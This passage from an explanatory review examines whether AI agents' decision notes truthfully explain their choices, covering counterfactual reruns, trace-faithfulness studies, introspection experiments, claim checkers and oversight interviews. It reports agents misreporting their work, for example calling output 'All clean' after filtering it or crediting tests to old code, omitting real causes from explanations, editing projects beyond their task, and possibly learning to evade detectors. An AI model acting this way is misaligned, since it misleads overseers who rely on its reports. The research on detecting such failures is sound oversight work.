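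Adding a brief mention of the missing information to such reports made no detectable difference. Adding evidence from the log raised scores by about 19 points compared with the mention alone. The researchers chose that evidence with the correct answers in view, so the true benefit is probably smaller. The result still supports including the test output in a decision note rather than only stating that a test took place.

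*Handoff notes*, which one agent leaves for another that takes over an unfinished task, are closer to running notes than a final report is. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares several forms of them on coding tasks, with mixed results. In one task, only the agent with structured notes succeeded. Those notes identified the bug, the relevant test and what remained uncertain about the first agent's partial fix. In another, the agent with structured notes failed because the notes didn't make clear whether the earlier work had passed its tests, while agents with a free-form summary or the raw log succeeded. A template can therefore lose an important detail that doesn't fit any of its fields, which is a good reason to leave room for free text.

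Some of the second agents also trusted the first one's interpretation too much and continued with an unproductive approach without rechecking the code. The prompt in that study therefore told them to treat the notes as evidence to verify. The engineer can give the same instruction to any session that continues her billing project, especially for entries about what the previous session tested or ruled out.

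## Do the notes give the reasons that drove the decision?

The engineer can use the execution log to confirm that job-queue library A did better in the agent's latency benchmark, but not that the agent chose A for that reason. To find out, she has to change something and let the agent choose again.

### The counterfactual test

She restores the session to the point just before the choice, removes one possible cause, and lets the agent continue. She has to do this many times, because a model can make different choices from the same input. Its explanations can vary too, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as evidence about faithfulness. The effect of a possible cause *c* is the change in the probability of the choice:

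> effect of c = P(choice | full context) − P(choice | context without c)

Suppose the agent had read the existing mail code before choosing, and a colleague had left a comment there: "we're moving everything to A". The 02:14 entry cites the benchmark and never mentions the comment. The engineer runs each version 50 times and gets these invented results:

| What the agent has in its context | Reruns that pick A | Effect of the missing item |
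|---|---|---|
| Everything it had before the choice | 45 of 50 (90%) | |
| Everything except the latency benchmark | 44 of 50 (88%) | 2 percentage points |
| Everything except the code comment | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 percentage points |

The comment had a large effect and the benchmark had little or none, so the entry is probably unfaithful, even though every figure in it is correct. The comment wasn't the only cause, because the agent still picked A in 40% of reruns without it.

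With 50 reruns per version, the margin of error is about 16 points for the comment's effect and 12 for the benchmark's. She can be confident that the comment mattered, but she can't rule out a modest effect from the benchmark. To distinguish a true effect of two points from zero, she would need about 1,900 reruns of each version.

These averages can't show whether the comment changed the agent's choice that night. Suppose 100 runs are each played once with the comment and once without it, and the agent picks A in 90 of them with the comment and in 40 without it. Removing the comment must switch at least 50 of the 90 to B, and it can't switch more than 60, because only 60 runs end with B when the comment is removed. So the comment was decisive in between 56% and 67% of the runs where the agent saw it and picked A. Even with such a large effect, there is at least a one-in-three chance that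 the agent would have picked A that night anyway.

### When causes overlap

A cause can matter even if its measured effect is small. Suppose A's manual also advertises fast job starts. Without the benchmark, the agent relies on the manual and picks A in 88% of reruns. Without the manual's claim, it relies on the benchmark and picks A in 89%. Without either, it picks A in 55%. Speed then has an effect of 35 points, but removing only one source doesn't reveal it because the agent can rely on the other. The entry would be right that speed mattered, though it would still omit the comment.

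Removing one item can also remove several causes at once. If the comment had said "we're moving everything to A because B is too slow", deleting it would remove both a team decision and a claim about speed. The engineer could separate their effects by testing one version of the comment with only the decision and another with only the claim.

The agent may also replace what she removed. If it notices that nobody has compared the libraries, it might run the benchmark again before choosing, and then rerunning the agent wouldn't test anything.

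Finally, an edit can change the choice merely by disturbing the text, as the filler did in Mendi and Bent's experiments. The engineer could check for this by deleting an unrelated comment of the same length. If that also lowered the share of reruns that pick A, she would have to compare the effects of the two deletions instead of attributing the whole drop to the colleague's comment.

### Restoring the moment of choice

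This is harder with an agent than with a single question, because the choice depends on files, running programs and hours of earlier text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should freeze a working copy of the run, alter only the history the agent sees, and let it continue. They also want researchers to measure how well the copy reproduces the original. They found several methods that rerun agents from saved points, but none that reports this measurement. Small details can affect the match. In one of their checks, they restored the position of a random-number stream, and all 24 replays then agreed with the live run.

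*ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a control to tests of why agents fail. It replaces one action and continues the run five times, then restores the same point and replays the agent's original action five times. The second set shows how often the result changes by chance or because of the replay itself. The engineer's 90% should come from unedited reruns like these, not from the one night she recorded.

Compaction may also make it impossible to reconstruct the earlier state, as *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) warns. The engineer would need a copy of the context as it stood at 02:14. She would also have to remove any later text in which the agent repeated the comment, including in its reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 may not accept its thinking blocks after such an edit, so she might have to drop the reasoning altogether, which would be a second change.

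Researchers have nevertheless measured how small changes affect agents' choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex each analysed data 20 times under an ordinary prompt and 20 times under one that asked for results supporting a particular hypothesis about immigration. The second prompt changed how often each agent made particular modelling decisions, but the changes in one agent were almost uncorrelated with those in the other (−0.06). The causes of one agent's choices may therefore be a poor guide to the causes of another's.

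Some causes of a decision would be very unlikely to appear in a decision log. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), four agents analysed data in which an exposure had a harmful effect. They were more likely to try a method that made the harm look smaller if the topic was vaccination rather than alcohol. An agent could easily justify that method on statistical grounds without mentioning the topic, and its context might not contain any text that identified the topic as a reason.

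### The closest tests of decision notes

No published study appears to apply the counterfactual test to an agent's running decision notes or to the rejected options in them. The available evidence is indirect and comes from short explanations of single choices, reasoning traces, and models' reports of their general preferences.

The closest experiment is in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026). Four models had to choose whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, and to explain the choice in three to five sentences. A model could lose points for inspecting, and lost more if the system failed after deployment. Tafveez then took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence, changed one factor and asked again. The table shows how often the model switched to inspecting, and how often its new explanation mentioned the changed factor.

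| Change to the scenario | Selected cases that switched | New explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| No cost for inspecting | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| More severe potential problem | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named report to search for instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Problem more likely (Claude Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

The explanations covered cost and severity well but were much worse at covering how the scenario presented the evidence, which often changed the decision without being mentioned. Changing the presentation also meant rewording the statements about probability and severity, so presentation alone may not explain the whole effect. Tafveez also chose cases where a change was likely to matter, so these percentages don't show how often such omissions occur in general.

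The result for probability is less damaging than it looks, because Sonnet 4.6 may have taken the higher probability into account and still concluded that inspecting wasn't worthwhile. A reason can play a part in a decision without being enough to reverse it. Including a minor factor in an explanation is also less misleading than leaving out a decisive one.

For rejected options, the best available test is *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026). Models answered a question by choosing among several candidates, each with a short profile, and explained why they had ruled one out. In one case, the question was which film's director had died later. The reason Llama-3.1-8B gave for rejecting one film was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film and cited the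 new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

Few cases were this clear. In about 380 comparisons with three small models, the missing fact changed the model's decision in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. The difference is real, but the stated reason rarely determined the decision by itself. With three other models the counts were 10 and 6, which could be chance.

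In a version with six candidates, even the irrelevant sentence made the model switch to a candidate more often when Rastogi added it to the one the model had named than to one the model hadn't mentioned. The named candidate was probably the runner-up, so any change to the text could lead the model to choose it. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, Rastogi could have mistaken some of this effect for evidence that the stated reasons were genuine.

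Many of the reasons were also false. In about 32% of specific rejections, the model complained that a profile lacked a fact it actually contained. Asking the model for a rejected candidate raised the share of answers that included one from 21% to 73%, but the share of false complaints hardly changed. This is mildly encouraging for using a "rejected option" field in a template, although these were small models answering short questions.

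### What reasoning traces leave out

Most experiments on stated reasons examine reasoning traces. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and justified it with arguments that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models trained to reason, planting hints in their prompts. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), the traces mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model used it.

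Both experiments put the cue in the prompt, but an agent on a long run gets most of its information from tool results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test of whether this difference matters. Its questions include how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and its cues reveal the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The same cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, and it is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, that the model has to infer it from.

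The researchers measured how often the trace included a stated decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that matched the user's preference. For all 15 open-weight models, these stated decisions were less common when the cue came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They were also less common for all 15 when the model had to infer the preference.

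These figures probably make the traces look somewhat less faithful than they were. Answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, and each question had two sides, so some would have matched by coincidence. In those cases the model never decided to tailor its answer, so the trace had no such decision to record. Coincidental matches may be more common for tool results if models pay less attention to them, which could explain part of the gap. OLMo, for example, followed cues from tools relatively rarely.

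Even so, the finding suggests that the code comment is the sort of cause an agent would leave out, because it reached the agent through a tool result, in a file opened for another purpose. An "evidence consulted" field might not help much either. Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. They measured how often models followed a cue without acknowledging this in the trace. The gap in this rate between user and tool cues narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models acknowledged user cues less often.

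### Whether the reasons lead to the choice

A note can also fail more simply, if its reasons don't support the stated decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested this by having language models play poker, first comparing the action each model said it would take with the action it took. When a program inferred the intended action from the model's prose, the two differed 26% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to put their decision on a labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

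Most of the original disagreement came from the program's mistakes. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the program often picked the wrong one. Anyone comparing an agent's notes with its actions could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to give each entry a separate line for the decision.

Wang then had models write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, the rule for choosing, and their decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the break-even chance by more than five points, but it only called, because it considered the hand "marginal". Haiku misapplied its own rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11%, and was too cautious in all but one of them. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in 3%. In a separate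 comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

In these hands, the vague remark about a marginal hand explains the decision better than the numbers and the rule do, even though they look like the reason for it. The job-queue entry could have the same problem if the agent reported its measurements but chose on a general impression of which library was safer. The engineer can spot this only when the stated reasons favor a different library from the one the agent chose.

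A reason that the agent writes before acting can influence what it does. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), researchers gave an agent a false but plausible argument for the wrong action in a simulated household task. The original model took that action 82% of the time, and a version trained to judge actions critically took it 28% of the time. A reason in a note written before the agent acts may therefore be a real cause of the action. But something else may have led the agent to write that reason. If the comment made it favour A and it then wrote an argument about speed, both could have affected the choice.

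### Evidence that models can report their reasons

There is also good evidence that models can sometimes describe what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher weighted total. The models saw 50 example choices per character but never the weights.

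The researchers then asked the models to make new choices and worked out each model's weights from them. In separate sessions, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01 when asked to guess them. The models couldn't have found the right answers by common sense, because the weights were random, and they had no earlier choices in their context to infer them from.

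Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled: for new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that developers could train models to explain their ordinary choices better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which sets a demanding standard for introspection, calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field.

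Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose in a certain way might also have taught it to describe itself that way, without inspecting its own workings. In a simple example of this kind of learning from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with randomly assigned words. It could then predict its first word when asked, although they had never trained it on that question. An engineer cares more about whether a report is right than about how the model produced it, but a report that depends on past training may be less reliable for a new kind of decision.

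*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, co-written by Plunkett, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. All sizes of Qwen3 learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to recover its ability to report the reasons. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative scores for their reports, which means the reports tended to point the wrong way. Partway through training, the largest model scored 0.82 on its choices but only 0.25 on its reports. Of the two Gemma 4 models tested, only the larger showed strong results.

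The same researchers also compared which parts of the newly trained weights mattered when a model made choices and when it reported its preferences. The overlap was much greater in 32 models with accurate reports (average similarity score 0.34) than in 32 with inaccurate ones (0.08). This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same internal information as the choices and aren't lucky guesses. An engineer using a closed model can't run this test, but the model's developer could.

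Another way to test explanations is to see whether they help someone predict what a model will do next, which is often what a supervisor wants to know. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The result held for reasoning traces as well as for explanations written for users. Explanations are therefore informative, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

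These results are compatible with the experiments with hidden cues. Plunkett and colleagues gave the model a list of five attributes and asked about each one. An agent writing a decision note has to work out for itself which of the thousands of things in its context mattered. It may be able to say how much weight it gives to speed but not think to mention a comment in the mail code. The engineer might learn more by asking directly whether the comment affected the choice, but a direct question can prompt a model to invent an answer.

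### How people explain their own choices

People also have trouble identifying the reasons that drove their decisions. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published "Telling More Than We Can Know", a review of experiments on how well people explain their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked.

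Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead give whatever reason seems plausible, based on shared ideas about why people do things. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation often gave the same explanations as the people in it. People can therefore be right about their reasons when the true cause is obvious but wrong when it is less obvious, such as when the position of a pair of stockings influences their choice.

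Later experiments on "choice blindness" showed that people will even explain choices they didn't make. Rastogi cites one in which participants chose between photographs of faces and were then handed the one they had rejected. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the photograph they were handed.

This comparison fits language models well, since they learned to explain choices from human writing. "Library A was faster" is a more obvious reason for an engineer to give than "I saw a comment in another file." But people can sometimes report their reasons accurately. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people's reports of how they weighed different attributes correlated with their actual weights at about 0.80, slightly above the models' scores after training. People seem to do best when they compare a few clear attributes, and the same may be true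 of models.

### Justifying a choice and causing it

A reason can be useful to the engineer even if it didn't cause the choice. In "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that nobody designs software in a fully rational way, because requirements change, people make mistakes, and designers bring in favourite ideas from earlier projects. They still recommended writing the documents that a rational process would have produced. They compared this to mathematics, where a published proof is usually much tidier than the process of finding it, and more useful to readers.

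Parnas and Clements's argument addresses part of the worry about invented reasons, although they weren't replying to Nisbett and Wilson. A later programmer who wants to know whether a design makes sense needs a clear argument for it, not an account of what its author was thinking. Parnas and Clements also wanted designers to record which alternatives they had rejected and why, so that maintainers wouldn't have to work this out again.

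Other traditions of design records have similar aims. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes issue-based information systems, in which planners write down each issue, the possible positions on it, and the arguments for and against each position. Readers can assess those arguments without knowing which one persuaded the planners.

The engineer can treat the job-queue entry in the same way. If she only wants to decide whether to keep library A, she can judge the arguments for it without knowing why the agent chose it. She needs to know why only if she wants to predict or change what the agent does next. For example, if the team abandoned its move to A last year, she should delete the comment before it misleads another agent, but she won't find the comment by reading an argument about latency.

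Researchers can also test whether a reason justifies a choice, but this is a different test from the one at the start of this section. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs systems for making predictions from data and explains each design. If the agent says that a certain piece of data is important, their software removes it, retrains the system and measures how much accuracy falls. In simplified form, the score for a design is:

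> score = average over the stated reasons of max(0, accuracy of the design − accuracy with that reason contradicted)

This test changes the finished product, while the counterfactual test changes the information the agent had when it chose. Suppose the agent includes a customer's age because an old script did, and then says that age is important for accuracy. If removing age makes the predictions worse, the reason gets a good score although it had nothing to do with the choice. Conversely, an agent may include age because it expects a benefit, and the test may show that age adds nothing even though the reason is faithful.

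Overlapping causes complicate this test too. For example, if the data includes both age and date of birth, removing only one may make no difference. When the agent gives three or more reasons of this kind, the software can therefore remove several pieces of data together, but the result won't show which of them mattered.

Lee and colleagues also let the agent test the importance of pieces of data before it committed to its reasons. On four of six datasets, the agent then gave fewer reasons and a larger share passed the check, though most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. But on one of the four, a credit-scoring task, the score on fresh data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from how the software scores small designs, and the study used only one model. Still, the result points to a risk in checking notes only for good arguments. An agent that knows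 which reasons will pass can select those, which would give the engineer a more convincing log but no better guide to why the agent made its choices.

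## How notes are checked, and what readers do with them

An engineer who returns to forty decision notes can't check them all thoroughly. She can check some claims against the execution log in a minute, but others would take an evening of reruns. It makes sense to start with the claims she can confirm from the records and leave the agent's reasons until last.

### A checking procedure

The table lists six steps in that order. (A code diff is a line-by-line list of the differences between two versions of the code.)

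| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Split the note into claims | Which statements the records could confirm or contradict | Every claim |
| Match each claimed action to a tool call | That the agent took the action | Whether the action worked |
| Match each claimed result to the check that produced it | That the result is real and applies to the right version | Anything the check didn't cover |
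| Compare described changes with the code diff | That the agent changed the code as described | Whether the new code has the intended effect |
| Look for signs that the agent examined a rejected option | That the agent looked at the option before choosing | Whether the stated objection decided the matter |
| Rerun the choice without a suspected cause | How much that cause affects the choice | Causes that nobody suspected |

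Suppose the notes on the invoice service include this entry:

> *Invented entry, 04:40*
>
> I moved the retries for failed invoice emails from mailer.py to worker.py, with a limit of three attempts. All 14 retry tests pass. I rejected the email provider's own retries because they can send a customer the same invoice twice.

This entry contains at least six claims: that the agent moved the retries, that it set the limit at three, that it ran the tests, that all 14 passed, that the provider's retries can send duplicates, and that the agent rejected them for that reason. Splitting the entry into separate claims keeps readers from believing a false one because the others are true. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places. For one of them, a button on a chart, it had loaded the pop-up's code but never put the pop-up on the page. A reader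 who treats "seven places" as a single claim has to accept or reject all seven together.

The log has a command that ran the retry tests at 04:21, so the agent did run them. Checking notes against the log this way can't reveal actions that the notes omit. To find those, the engineer has to start from the riskier tool calls, such as deletions and installations, and look for a note about each one.

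The output from 04:21 does report 14 passing tests, but the log also records an edit to worker.py at 04:33, so the tests passed on an earlier version of the code. She should also read the whole output, not only the line the agent relied on. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". That left only a statement that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The tool can print the same line when it has found problems, so the line showed only that the tool had run.

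Even complete output may come from a test that covers very little. One agent tested a plugin's startup with a simulated client, which took 19 milliseconds, and reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

The bigger problem in the invoice service's diff is that the agent added a retry loop to worker.py but left the old one in mailer.py. Each of the worker's three attempts can now trigger three attempts in the mailer, so the service may try to send an email nine times, even though a test of worker.py alone would still pass.

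A change can also match its description but have no effect. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. A reader checking the diff would have confirmed the edit, but the page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.

For the rejected option, she looks for signs that the agent read about the provider's retries before it wrote its own retry code. If it opened the relevant manual page, she can check the claim about duplicate invoices there. If it opened the page only after writing its own retry code, it may have been looking for support for a decision it had already made. If it never opened the page, it may still have considered the option using what it learned in training, but then the claim about duplicates has no source and she should look it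 up.

She still doesn't know whether the risk of duplicates caused the choice. Perhaps an older project in the same folder keeps its retry code in a file called worker.py, and the agent copied that structure. She could test this by removing that project and rerunning the decision many times. This is worth the effort only if she expects agents to face similar choices again.

Yang and colleagues suggest checking routinely and concentrating on claims that determine what people accept, deploy or build on. They found that when users challenged a false or unsupported claim, resolving it took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. In a tenth of cases, the agent's activity took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking. By contrast, checking whether a test ran after the last edit takes about a minute.

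### Having a model check the claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that automates part of this procedure. It gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares them with the record, and labels each one faithful (meaning accurate) or unfaithful, with its evidence. The instructions draw on the researchers' categories of common mistakes, such as crediting a result to the wrong version. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

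They scored both methods against their own hand-checked labels for 2,356 claims. Precision is the share of a method's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches. The F1 score combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, for a macro-F1 of 93.06%. The plain request scored 67.92% and 92.93%, for a macro-F1 of 80.42%. Both methods did well on faithful claims, which are far more common, so the averages understate the difference on unfaithful claims, which is the one that matters to a reader. The published percentages imply the counts in this table.

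| Method | Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 86.98% | 42 | 90.93% |
| Plain request | 289 | 59.71% | 78 | 78.75% |

An engineer who simply asks a strong model to find false claims can expect it to miss about two in five. FaithDetector misses about one in eight, so a report with no flagged claims could still contain a false one.

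In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that the installation command npm install had created a file called package-lock.json, because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file was there. The researchers accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed beforehand, the command had succeeded in the same folder, and the command normally creates this file. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), which audits automatic detectors of agent behaviour on arithmetic and chemistry tasks, identifies a similar problem, in which a detector applies its own rule correctly but still describes a run misleadingly. Readers therefore need to see the evidence behind each alarm as well as the label.

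These results are much better than those of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model judge, which agreed with hand-coding on only 56% of a sample. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share some of FaithDetector's errors, which would inflate its score. They also tested it on reports written after the work, not on running notes. FaithDetector could flag the claim about the 14 tests, but it can't determine whether the agent rejected the provider's retries because of duplicates.

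Yang and colleagues warn that training agents on such verdicts could teach them to evade the detector. Penalising only false claims would also reward agents for claiming less, including about work they had done.

### Comparing notes with an independent log

In Vispute and Kadam's format, the agent fills in a record for every step, including its tool calls, so it could misreport those too. They address this with a second set of logs that the agent can read but not change. One program passes messages between the agent and its tools and copies every request and reply. Another records each shell command before it runs, and a third records which files are created, changed or deleted.

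After the run, a script called the reconciler compares these logs with the agent's records. It looks for reported calls that never happened and real calls that the agent left out, and checks that tool names and inputs match. This would catch an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. The reconciler combines the results into a "fidelity score" between 0 and 1.

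So far this is a proposal. Vispute and Kadam have deployed an early version of their system but report no fidelity scores. They plan to measure how often each kind of mismatch occurs and whether longer investigations have more mismatches. They also want experts to rate 50 of the agent's stated intentions, because the reconciler can't verify them.

A high score would not mean that the agent's conclusions were sound. For example, the agent wrongly cited a name lookup to rule out a network fault, but the reconciler would report no error because the lookup did take place, with the tool and input that the agent recorded.

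### Labels for actions without evidence

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which compares what an agent does with the evidence it has. Their software divides the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it checks whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, whether the agent's text supports that, and whether any tool result supports it. A language model proposes the answers, and the software discards any "yes" that doesn't point to a specific place in the record. The three answers then determine a label.

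| Agent acts as if settled | Agent's own text supports it | Tool results support it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

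Vineis and colleagues count the last four as mismatches. An agent misses external evidence, for example, when it keeps searching for a price after a tool has returned it.

A "self grounded" label can rest on a mistaken note. The billing agent's false note that nothing else used the old account numbers would count as internal evidence, so the software would treat the agent's deletion of the column as consistent with the information it had. An engineer who sees the label therefore has reason to look further.

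The researchers tested the method on question-answering tasks, not on coding or decision notes. A person filled in the same kind of record by hand for 32 runs. Compared with these reference records, the software's records scored an average of 0.816 out of 1, while those from a model that filled in the whole record from a single prompt scored 0.061. Under the strict scoring, one wrong pointer could make an entry count as an error, so the model may have captured much more of the run than its score suggests.

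They also compared ways of writing the explanation in ordinary prose. When a model wrote it directly from the log, a human evaluator rated 73% of the explanations positively for completeness but rejected 46% outright as unfaithful to the log. A model acting as judge approved the overall quality of 83% of the same 23 explanations, while the human approved 22%.

The judge did better when it could compare the explanations with the structured record, flagging 14 of the 16 that the human considered unfaithful. An engineer who uses a second model should therefore give it the relevant evidence and a specific claim to check, rather than ask for its opinion of the notes as a whole.

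### How people read agents' records

In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they wanted a record of an agent's activity to review afterwards. One had asked an agent to change a single project and found that it had changed others in the same workspace. But some interviewees were willing to trust an agent without seeing everything it did, especially if they had other safeguards.

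Developers are less thorough with the records they already have. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. After a run, many spot-checked its output, explanations and change summaries. Some used the plan as a guide to what the agent had done and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A developer who trusts passing tests in this way would probably accept the entry about invoice retries, because it reports 14 of them.

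One developer described reading the agent's reason for each piece of work, seeing that the work matched it, and then reading the final summary. Comparing the work with the reason can reveal a contradiction. But a false reason usually fits the action too, so a match is weak evidence that the reason is true.

Some developers also relied on the agent most for subjects they knew little about. One said they usually had to trust the model about libraries they had never used. The engineer with the job-queue entry may have the same problem, because she can follow an argument about two libraries without being able to tell whether it is right.

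Other developers were far stricter, and one read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that their participants mostly delegated small tasks, which made review easier. Reading every line after an overnight run would take much longer.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set an experiment's sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single faulty condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, but only because an expert thought the result looked suspicious. A code review could have caught the sample size error, but a decision log might not have mentioned it, since the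 agent may never have treated the number as a decision.

One researcher reported following their agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it laid out its options with reasons. The recommendations may have been good, or the reasons may have made them easy to accept. The interviews don't show which, because nobody checked how the choices turned out.

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which displays a run as a tree. Each branch is a direction the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and those it ruled out include its recorded reason. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. The runs had lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 22 postponed directions and six ruled-out ones.

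The researchers felt they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas (a median rating of 6.0, compared with 3.8), and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload. The ordinary log contained the same rejected options, but they had trouble finding them in it. This is a good reason to keep decisions in a separate file, even when the log is complete.

However, these results are all participants' own ratings, and Suh and colleagues didn't test whether Atlas helped anyone find more mistakes. The best sign that it might comes from a one-week trial with six of the participants. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Two others looked for why the agent chose its branches and found only the sequence of events.

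### Whether a convincing rationale helps

A clear explanation can help a reader find a mistake or persuade her to stop looking for one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with a web-browsing agent, each involving 12 people.

In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, it couldn't find the child's price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

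The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes that process especially prominent.

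For the last study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the detailed log and compared this interface with the original. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original interface.

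Their confidence changed more than their accuracy, as these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show.

| Participant's decision | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the original interface, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, but with the new interface they were about equally confident in both cases. People accepted few wrong answers, so the size of the change is uncertain. If the change is real, it matters for notes too, because a reader who doubts an entry is more likely to open the log.

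Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed to this. The interface displayed a tick whenever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if it hadn't. A decision note with every field filled in might reassure a reader in the same way.

The new interface did have some benefits. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. Participants in the earlier comparison also praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors.

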